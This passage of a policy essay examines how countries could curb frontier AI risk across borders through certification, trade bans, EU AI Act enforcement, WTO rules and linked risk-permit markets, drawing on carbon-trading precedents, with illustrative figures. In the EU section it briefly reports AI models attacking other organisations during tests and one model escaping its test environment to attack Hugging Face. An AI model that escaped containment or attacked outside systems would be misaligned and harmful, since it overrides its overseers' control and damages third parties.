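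AI would also be harder to stop at the border than aircraft or ships, which have to land or dock, because customers can reach a foreign model from a laptop. Products made with uncertified models would be even harder to stop. A car maker might have used one to design a part, or a software company to write a few thousand lines of code, and the finished product might show no sign of it. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where auditors follow certified wood from one certified firm to the next. Companies would need similar records of every model they used. A ban on direct access to uncertified models would be far easier to run and would probably cover most of the revenue that matters to a frontier developer.

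### What has become of the proposal

No government appears to have created an IAIO. The UN's AI dialogue has no power to certify anyone. It brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and its next session is due in New York in May 2027.

Some parts of a certification system exist separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on AI governance, includes indicators for cross-border cooperation, such as whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement, whether the country has signed an AI agreement with another regulator, and whether it reviews foreign AI services for compliance. These are useful foundations, but a country could meet all of them without limiting risk at all.

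Later proposals put more weight on chips and on treaties among the leading powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would combine national rules with an international agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict frontier development and research and apply pressure, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

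*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement between NATO members and China, with less capable states outside, and says it is uncertain whether countries with and without advanced AI will keep gaining from trade with each other. This uncertainty applies to any plan based on trade, because a country that could use advanced AI to make most of what it needs would be less deterred by the threat of losing a foreign market.

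### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The best-known case of a trade restriction that helped an environmental treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosols. Article 4 required members to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was meeting the treaty's limits could be exempt from these restrictions.

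Members also considered banning goods made *with* the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Refusing goods whose supply chains use uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's success. Without them, a country could have stayed out, benefited from the protected ozone layer and attracted the industry that members were closing down. The restrictions made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. Every UN member has now ratified the treaty.

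An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for a risk cap. Suppose each developer's profit from a market is proportional to that market's size. The founding members hold 30% of the world market and shut out developers from countries without a cap. Four other countries hold 15% each, and adopting a cap would cost their developers 20%, 35%, 50% and 70% of their profits. The first country joins because staying out would cost its developers 30% of their profits. Members then hold 45% of the market, which brings in the second country. Their share rises to 60%, which brings in the third, and then to 75%, which brings in the fourth.

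If the founders had held only 15%, nobody would have joined. If the second country's cost had been 50%, the process would have stopped after the first country joined. A country deciding whether to adopt a cap alone can't be sure which of these situations it is in, but if its market is small, other countries very likely won't follow.

Countries had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides its trade restrictions. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined only after that. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and a few companies made most of those chemicals. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no obvious substitute, and its developers' governments see far more at stake in it than they saw in refrigerants. Still, Trager and colleagues cite a wider study of treaties, which found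 that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

### The EU's power over foreign models

The EU AI Act is the existing law closest to a condition on developers. It covers companies outside the EU if they put an AI system or model on the EU market, or if people in the EU use its output (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, *Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable category, must test their models, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. An open licence does not exempt these developers, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

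The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with the rules, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments on systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

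Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, with reported revenue of $65 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion, roughly the price of 10 basis points of permits in the relocation example. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business, but it could not treat losing the whole EU market that way. The power to exclude a model from the market is therefore probably the stronger threat to a company with many European customers.

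The Commission does not appear to have restricted any general-purpose model by early December 2026, but it has begun formally requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

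The Commission has been more open about the sanction since OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission confirmed that both companies had received its questions, as cash.ch reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The European Commission's explanatory page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks as the first choice and formal powers as the fallback.

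The Act would need a wider reach to support a risk cap, which has to cover every training run. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Some lawyers dispute that the rules apply even in that case.

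Yew and colleagues describe another gap in the Act, which exempts models that companies develop and put into service only for scientific research. They compare this to an exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research". A similar exemption in a risk cap would be worse than an ordinary loophole, because the most dangerous work on a new model may happen while it is still a research project.

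The Commission may also lack the staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Those people would have to check documents and test models, and estimating each developer's basis points of risk would add to that work.

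### When governments cut off access

The first test of cutting off a leading AI service came in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. Service resumed on 28 April, after the company had added privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. One medium-sized market changed a leading developer's conduct in four weeks, but the changes were easy to make. We can infer little from this about whether OpenAI would have delayed a training run to get those customers back.

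In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the block's effect by tracking the hourly GitHub output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round internet restrictions rose at the same time, so some users evidently got round the block.

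A later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, casts doubt on the 50% figure. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found no such general collapse. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence supports a short disruption, but how much it harmed users is uncertain.

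Restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced mixed results. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered its chatbot blocked after the company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February, and they resumed in April after the company had addressed some of the regulator's privacy complaints. Australia and Taiwan barred the app from government devices. All these measures concerned privacy or national security, and none required DeepSeek to make its next model less dangerous.

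These restrictions also applied mainly to DeepSeek's own service. The company had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, before the first of the restrictions, and Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers within days. A business that no longer trusted DeepSeek's servers could use the same model on Microsoft's. That solved much of the privacy problem, because the data no longer went to China, but it would have done nothing about risks in the model itself.

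A government can also stop its own companies from supplying models to foreigners. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* describes how the United States kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from foreign nationals in 2026. It argues that the embargo branded allies as adversaries and increased their interest in AI they control themselves. An import restriction could have a similar effect on a country it shut out, which might then fund its own frontier models, raising risk outside the cap.

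### Which foreign developers a restriction would reach

A restriction gives a foreign developer a reason to change only if the developer needs the restricting country's market, so the effect depends on how each developer makes its money.

Access to foreign models is easiest to restrict when they are offered as hosted services. The government can order the developer to stop serving home customers and put pressure on intermediaries. When an EU ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images began on 2 December 2026, the Commission immediately asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Some individuals will get round any block, but large businesses would mostly obey because they have lawyers, auditors and contracts. If those businesses provide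 most of a developer's revenue, evasion by individuals would do little to weaken the pressure on the developer.

Even a strict block puts no pressure on a developer that already stays out of the market. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so it would lose no revenue there if China admitted only low-risk foreign models.

Downloadable weights are as hard to control with a ban as with a border charge. A government can forbid domestic companies to host an uncertified model or build products on it. But the developer may earn almost nothing from those companies, so the ban would reduce domestic use, including some misuse, without giving the developer much reason to train its next model more safely. A government has more influence over developers that publish weights and also sell a hosted service, because it can require both to be certified before the service is allowed into its market.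 Caputo and colleagues suggest attracting open-weight developers with free evaluations and safety certificates, which might work for developers that want business users to trust them.

A sales ban does not affect the budget of a foreign state project, such as a military laboratory training a model for its own government, because the project has no customers in the home country to lose. Trager and colleagues deliberately limit their plan to civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expect arms control to be slower and harder. Certifying whole countries might put some indirect pressure on a government whose civilian companies want to export, but a government that considers the project vital would probably accept the lost exports. Limits on chip exports are more relevant to these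 projects, where the home country controls the supply.

Suppose that outside developers create 50 basis points of risk, as in the moderate-displacement example. Of these, 20 come from developers that sell hosted services to home customers, 15 from open-weight developers with no such sales, and 15 from a state project. A condition that halved the risk from the first group and did not affect the others would cut outside risk by 10 basis points. Displacement in that example added 18, so the net rise would be 8 and the leakage rate would fall from 30% to about 13%. If the state project accounted for 45 of the 50 and hosted services for only 5, the same condition would remove 2.5 basis points and leave the rate at about 26%.

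Restricting access also keeps home customers with capped developers, so less activity moves abroad. The calculation leaves out this benefit, which a border charge shares when it drives a foreign developer out of the home market.

### Trade law on bans

Trade rules are stricter for a ban than for a charge. Under the WTO's services agreement, a country that has promised full market access in a sector may not limit the number of suppliers or the quantity of a service. Many countries made such promises for computer services, but it is unsettled whether those promises cover hosted AI models.

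A government that shut out a foreign AI model could face a WTO challenge like the one Antigua brought against American laws that stopped foreign companies from taking bets over the internet. In 2005 the WTO's appeals body ruled that the United States had opened its market to such services and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws could be necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A government defending a ban on a foreign AI model would need to show that a domestic model with the same risk would also be taken off the market.

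The exception for measures that protect human life or health has a "necessity test". Trager and colleagues list what a panel would weigh:

- how important the protected interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to it;
- how far the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Preventing a catastrophe would easily satisfy the requirement of an important interest, but a foreign government could argue that a border charge would achieve the same with less harm to trade. The home government could answer that a charge needs a reliable estimate of risk, which a developer that refuses assessment will not provide. This answer is stronger for a ban on such developers than for a ban on every developer from a country without a cap. Trager and colleagues think restrictions would probably meet these requirements if they were effective and followed an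 internationally agreed standard. A country acting alone would lack the support of such a standard.

The security exception is worded more generously. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as a war or "other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs. A dangerous model that a private company trains in a friendly country would be weak grounds for claiming an emergency between states. A state project in a hostile country would be stronger grounds, but a ban on its sales would achieve almost nothing.

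## Linking national permit systems

Governments can use border charges and bans to deal with countries that have no cap. If a second country adopts a cap, the two governments can instead connect their permit systems, which economists call linking. Governments have linked carbon markets for about twenty years.

### Four kinds of connection

In a full link, each government accepts permits that the other issued, so developers in the two countries can trade with each other.

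In a one-way link, only one government accepts the other's permits. Norway did this from 2005 to 2007, when Norwegian companies could use EU allowances but EU companies could not use Norwegian ones. Australia planned to start the same way in 2015 and move to a full link with the EU by 2018, but its parliament abolished the carbon price in 2014.

Governments can also trade permits at an exchange rate. If the home government suspects that only half the permits its partner sells reflect a real cut in risk, it could require two partner permits for each basis point of risk.

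Under mutual recognition of assessments, each government accepts the other's risk estimates, so a developer that sells in both countries goes through one assessment. Permits do not cross the border. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories in this way.

An example with invented numbers shows how the options differ. Without a cap, developers in the home country would create 100 basis points of risk a year, and those in the partner country would create 45. The home government issues 60 permits of one basis point each, and the partner government issues 40. Each additional basis point that developers remove costs $5 million more than the last at home and $10 million more in the partner country. Home developers have to remove 40 basis points, so the last one costs $200 million, which is the price of a permit. Partner developers have to remove only 5, so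 a permit there costs $50 million.

Under a full link, home's developers buy the partner's cheaper permits. This raises the partner's price and lowers home's until both reach $150 million, when home's developers have bought 10 permits. Home's developers now remove 30 basis points of risk and the partner's remove 15. The two countries together still create 100 basis points.

| Arrangement | Price at home | Price in the partner country | Yearly saving for a 10-basis-point developer that moves from home to the partner |
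|---|---|---|---|
| No link, or mutual recognition only | $200m | $50m | $1.5bn |
| Two partner permits for one basis point at home | $189m | $94m | $0.9bn |
| Full link, or a one-way link in which home accepts partner permits | $150m | $150m | 0 |

The full link saves $750 million a year. Each country's gain is half the change in its permit price multiplied by the number of permits traded, so the home country gains $250 million and the partner gains $500 million. When a small country links with a large one, the small country usually has the larger price change, so it often gains more for its size.

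Linking leaves some people in each country worse off. Partner developers that have to buy permits now pay three times as much. If both governments auction every permit, the home government's revenue falls from $12 billion to $9 billion and the partner government's rises from $2 billion to $6 billion.

With one permit price, a developer cannot save on permits by moving between the two countries. If a developer moves anyway, it still has to surrender permits from the same pool, so total risk stays at 100 and neither government has to withdraw permits.

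Linking does much less to prevent leakage to countries outside the linked market. For a home developer with 10 basis points of risk, it reduces the saving from moving to a country with no cap from $2 billion to $1.5 billion a year. For a developer in the partner country with the same risk, it raises the saving from $500 million to $1.5 billion. Joining a stricter country's permit market therefore gives a country's own developers a stronger reason to leave, unless the linked countries also adopt common border measures.

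### Why a country might issue more permits

The example assumed that neither government changed its cap after linking. But a government that can sell permits abroad can earn money by issuing more of them. In *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, Helm (2003) compared the caps that countries would set in their own interest with and without trade. He found that trade doesn't necessarily reduce pollution. Countries that care more about the environment usually issue fewer permits once they can trade, but countries that care less may issue enough extra permits to raise the total.

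Suppose each government in the example had originally set its cap where the cost of the last cut equalled the harm that one more basis point of risk would do to its own residents. That harm would then be $200 million for home and $50 million for the partner.

After linking, the partner can sell a permit for about $150 million, while issuing it does the partner $50 million of harm, so it issues more. Home issues fewer, because its developers can replace a missing permit for less than $200 million. They settle with the partner issuing 55 permits, up from 40, and home issuing 52.5, down from 60. The price is then $125 million and the partner sells 22.5 permits. Selling one more would bring in $125 million but lower the price of the others by about $3.3 million each, or $75 million in total, leaving $50 million, which is just enough to cover the harm to the partner.

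The partner issues more permits than its developers would have used with no cap. Total risk is 107.5 basis points with the link, compared with 100 without it, and Home's developers pay $375 million a year more.

The effect of linking on total risk depends on which country can cut risk more cheaply. If costs rose by $10 million per basis point at home and $5 million in the partner country, total risk would, by the same reasoning, be 115 basis points without a link and 107.5 with one.

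In *The Case for International Emission Trade in the Absence of Cooperative Climate Policy*, Carbone, Helm and Rutherford (2009) put Helm's game into a model of the world economy and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found that a trading agreement could double the emission cuts countries would make without trade.

One remedy is for a joint body to set every country's cap. D'Amato (2011), in *A note on international emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, found that this led to a higher permit price, better environmental quality and greater total welfare than national caps did. But some countries might refuse to join, in some cases even if they were offered a larger share of the permits.

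Until 2012, each EU member state proposed how many emissions allowances to give its own industry, and the plans needed the European Commission's approval. For 2008 to 2012, the Commission cut the proposed totals by about a tenth overall. Since 2013 the EU has had a single cap. The Commission could overrule member states because they had already given it that power, and no international body has such power over AI.

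### Lenient assessors

A government that issues extra permits has to change a published number, but with risk permits it could get the same result by letting its assessors become more lenient.

In the linked example, before either government changes its cap, the partner's developers create 30 basis points of risk, surrender 30 permits and sell 10. If the partner's assessors then cut every risk estimate by a third, the same 30 basis points count as 20, which frees another 10 permits. If the partner's developers change nothing else and home's developers use those permits, total risk rises to 110 basis points, even though neither cap has changed. Once everyone adjusts to the lower permit price, it reaches about 112.

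Home would find this hard to prove, because experts' honest estimates already differ by far more than a third. The partner country's government could also get low estimates without anyone cheating, by appointing assessors who sincerely think the danger is exaggerated.

Carbon trading can raise total emissions when credits depend on estimates instead of meters. Under the Kyoto climate treaty's Joint Implementation scheme, countries sold credits for projects that cut emissions below what would otherwise have happened, and companies in the EU market could use them. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, concluded that about three-quarters of the credits probably did not represent extra cuts, and estimated that the scheme may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Most of the credits came from Ukraine and Russia, whose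 governments could approve projects without international review.

To protect a risk link, governments could appoint one body of assessors for all members, or have each country's assessors recheck a sample of the other's work. Home could also limit how many foreign permits its developers use, as the EU did with international credits. If the limit were 5 permits, lenient assessment abroad could add at most 5 basis points of risk at home. California makes companies replace certain credits that regulators later find invalid, which gives buyers a reason to check quality. A similar rule would work badly here, because regulators may never discover that a risk estimate was too low.

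### Links between carbon markets

California and Quebec linked their carbon markets in January 2014. Each government sets its own cap, but they hold joint auctions and track permits in a shared registry. Californian law allows a link only if the governor finds that the partner's rules are at least as strict as the state's own and that California can enforce them.

Ontario joined California and Quebec's linked carbon market in January 2018. In June its voters elected Doug Ford, who had promised to abolish the province's carbon market, and his government cancelled it on 3 July. The linking agreement asked members to try to give a year's notice before leaving, but California and Quebec had to block transfers from Ontario accounts almost at once to keep allowances that were about to become worthless in Ontario from flooding their own market. By then about 13 million more allowances had left Ontario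 than had entered it, and California and Quebec later retired that many of their own. Companies in Ontario had spent more than C$2 billion on allowances, and the province offered up to C$5 million in compensation.

A similar exit from a risk link could leave total risk higher than if the countries had never linked. In the example, home's developers may create 70 basis points of risk because the partner's have cut theirs to 30. If the partner sold its 10 permits and then abandoned its cap, its developers would go back to 45, and total risk would be 115 until home cancelled the permits. If the caps had been separate, total risk would be 105 after the partner abandoned its cap.

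In 2017, after years of negotiation, the EU and Switzerland signed a treaty to link their emissions trading systems, and the link took effect in 2020. The treaty lists criteria that both systems must meet, including compulsory participation, a cap at least as strict as the EU's, and standards for monitoring and verification. Switzerland had to bring aviation into its market. Either side can suspend recognition of the other's allowances if the other breaks the rules, and either can end the treaty with six months' notice.

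The largest link, between the UK and EU carbon markets, has not yet started. The UK left the EU's market at the end of 2020 and opened its own in 2021. On 20 November 2026 the two sides announced an agreement to link, which they still have to ratify, and they aim to start on 1 January 2028. According to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026), allowances from either system will be valid in both from that date, including for emissions in 2027. Centre for Aviation's *EU and UK finalise negotiations to link emissions trading systems* (2026) gives the first joint deadline for surrendering them as 30 September 2028.

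The cap terms address the problem that Helm described. Mint's *EU Close to Deal to Link UK Carbon Market After Brexit Split*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, described the draft shortly before the summit. Under the draft, the EU would accept the UK's existing caps for 2028 to 2030. From 2031 the UK could issue at most 7.1% as many allowances as the EU, so it could not expand its supply unless the EU did too. The UK would also hold back at least 29.5 million allowances in a reserve, modelled on the one the EU uses to control a surplus.

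In return for access to the larger market, the UK will have to follow EU changes to the rules, with a "decision-shaping role" but no vote. According to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, the terms the two sides set for the talks also called for independent arbitration of disputes, with the EU's Court of Justice having the final say on EU law.

When the deal between the UK and the EU was announced, the legal texts were still unpublished, so the details of how either side could leave were not yet public (Peers 2026, *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations*). Peers explains that treaties supplementing the 2021 trade agreement between the UK and the EU normally end if that agreement does, unless they provide otherwise. A government could therefore lose a link because of a dispute about something else.

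The UK accepted these terms partly to escape the border charge. UK in a Changing Europe (2025), a research group, called exemption from each other's carbon border mechanisms the biggest benefit of linking. The British government expects the exemption to help £6.5 billion of exports a year. EU law requires a full link and an effective carbon price without special rebates before the exemption applies. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), also expects companies to meet their obligations more cheaply in a larger market that is easier to trade in.

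UK and EU permit prices began to converge before the two carbon markets were linked. When the two sides promised on 18 December 2025 to finish the linking talks, the gap between their permit prices shrank by 11.5% in a day, according to S&P Global's *UK carbon prices rally 5% on pledge to finalize linking negotiations* (2025). On the day of the agreement, a UK permit cost about £60 and an EU permit about €82, leaving the UK price roughly 12% lower. *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026) adds that British fossil-fuel power stations also pay a separate carbon tax of £18 a tonne, which the government has signalled will end in April 2028. A link equalises only the permit price, so other taxes and rules may still give a company reason to move.

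### How many countries, and which ones

A country with its own binding cap is a poor destination for displaced activity, because its developers can take on extra work only if they, or others in the same permit pool, cut risk elsewhere. Each country that adopts such a cap therefore removes one place to which risk can leak, even if it never links its permit system with another.

Models of carbon markets consistently show less leakage with wider coverage. Chen and colleagues estimate that covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. Which countries join can matter more than this average suggests. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Paroussos and colleagues, in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's climate effort, because China has a large market and energy-intensive industry. Those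 figures leave out leakage through cheaper fuel, for which a 2012 study by Boeters and Bollen found it crucial to include fuel exporters.

By this standard, the EU–UK link does little to reduce leakage to the rest of the world, since both sides already capped the emissions it covers. It mainly removes differences between the two neighbours.

Campolmi and colleagues simulated several groups of countries sharing the EU's carbon price. When Canada, the UK and the United States all adopted it, global emissions fell six times as much as when the EU acted alone, and seven times as much if the group also used tariffs and export subsidies to cancel leakage. Adding the United States cut emissions far more than the border measures did, and the EU came out better off only when the United States joined.

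### Clubs with trade penalties

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, to stop countries from enjoying a safer climate without paying for it. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon the goods contain, because it is meant to make staying out cost more than joining.

In Nordhaus's climate club model, countries make almost no serious effort under an agreement without penalties. Tariffs of a few per cent on non-members can hold together a large club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. The same tariffs work much less well at $100, because each country then saves more by leaving. A stricter AI cap would likewise need a heavier penalty.

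Later work supports the idea but with larger penalties. Campolmi and colleagues summarise a 2021 draft by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, who compared two uses of border taxes. When each country set taxes in its own interest, the world achieved 1% of the emission cuts that full cooperation would bring, while a climate club could achieve up to 60%. The published version, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), gives a range of 33% to 68% for a club, depending on which countries start it. Members tax non-members' goods at the rates that serve members best, which is a harsher penalty than a charge that only offsets leakage.

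Both models assume that members carry out their threats and that non-members do not retaliate. Neither assumption is safe, and Nordhaus's tariffs would break current WTO commitments. The United States already charges tariffs of far more than a few per cent on many Chinese goods, so an American AI club might have more influence over China by offering to remove tariffs than by threatening to add them.

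Competition over AI rules could push governments towards clubs. Lancieri argues that governments have to balance the risk of companies choosing the laxest country against the risk of a patchwork of incompatible rules, and that this encourages countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules. But he also expects the high stakes and differing interests to push governments towards isolation.

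### Which countries an AI link would need

Three partly overlapping groups of countries matter for linking AI permit systems. The first, chiefly the United States and China, has the developers that create most of the risk. The second, which includes Malaysia and the Gulf states, has few frontier developers but could host training runs that move abroad. The third makes AI chips.

Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, according to Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The five chip-making countries resemble the fuel exporters in the carbon models because they could limit chip sales to developers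 outside the group.

Belfield's September 2024 proposal would have member countries require risk assessments before frontier training runs and reports on how data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and inspect companies and data centres. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that took part and complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would stop a country from setting itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

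Inspectors from such an agency could serve as common assessors for a permit link, which would reduce the risk that national regulators are too lenient. Chip tracking would help too. Belfield suggests a registry that could start with reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors could also look for hidden training runs by sending coded challenges to random chips. The response times would show whether the chips were busy without revealing what they were computing.

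Denying chips is a stronger penalty than a tariff for a country that wants to host AI, because it removes the reason developers would go there. It has less force against China because the United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, so the group could only offer to relax those restrictions. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could look antagonistic to China but says it would at least give China a way to regain access.

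His fourth institution is a project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly carry out frontier training runs. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allied countries paid different shares and received different levels of access. If the project replaced separate national efforts, its members would have no frontier runs to lure from one another. A permit market among them would also have little purpose, since a single developer would hold nearly all the permits.

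Belfield excludes China from the joint project because advanced AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is too high. He calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", though he leaves room for later agreements with adversaries. This leaves out the largest source of risk abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 basis points of risk arise outside an American cap, 40 of them from China. Linking with every other country would cover only the other 10.

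The closest the United States and China have come to negotiations is a dialogue they agreed on in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel can help governments respond to an accident, but it would not show either side how much risk the other allows. The talks could still help prepare for a cap if the two sides used them to compare methods of estimating risk.

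A full link between the United States and China looks unlikely even if both adopted caps. In the example, the home country's developers pay the partner $1.5 billion a year for permits. Congress would have to accept such payments to Chinese AI companies or the Chinese state, or Beijing would have to accept payments in the other direction. Each government would also have to trust the other's assessors with its own country's most valuable secrets. The EU and the UK needed common rules and a court with the final say on some of them, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept such terms from the other.

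The United States and China would lose little by not trading permits. Linking removes developers' reason to move between member countries, but American developers probably could not move to China anyway, because their own government would stop them. The two governments could instead agree on a cap for each country, make each cap conditional on the other, and let inspectors check the largest training runs. Without permit sales, neither government would profit from issuing extra permits or appointing lenient assessors, though each could still cheat to help its own developers. In the example, trade saves $750 million a year if both caps hold. If they do not, the extra 7.5 basis points of risk cost home's residents $1.5 billion by home's own valuation.

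Full linking makes more sense between allies such as the United States and the UK, whose companies already work in both countries and whose regulators could inspect each other's laboratories. A small ally would probably have to accept a fixed share of the larger country's permits, as the UK is doing with the EU in carbon trading. It would also need a plan in case a new government in the partner country cancels the cap.
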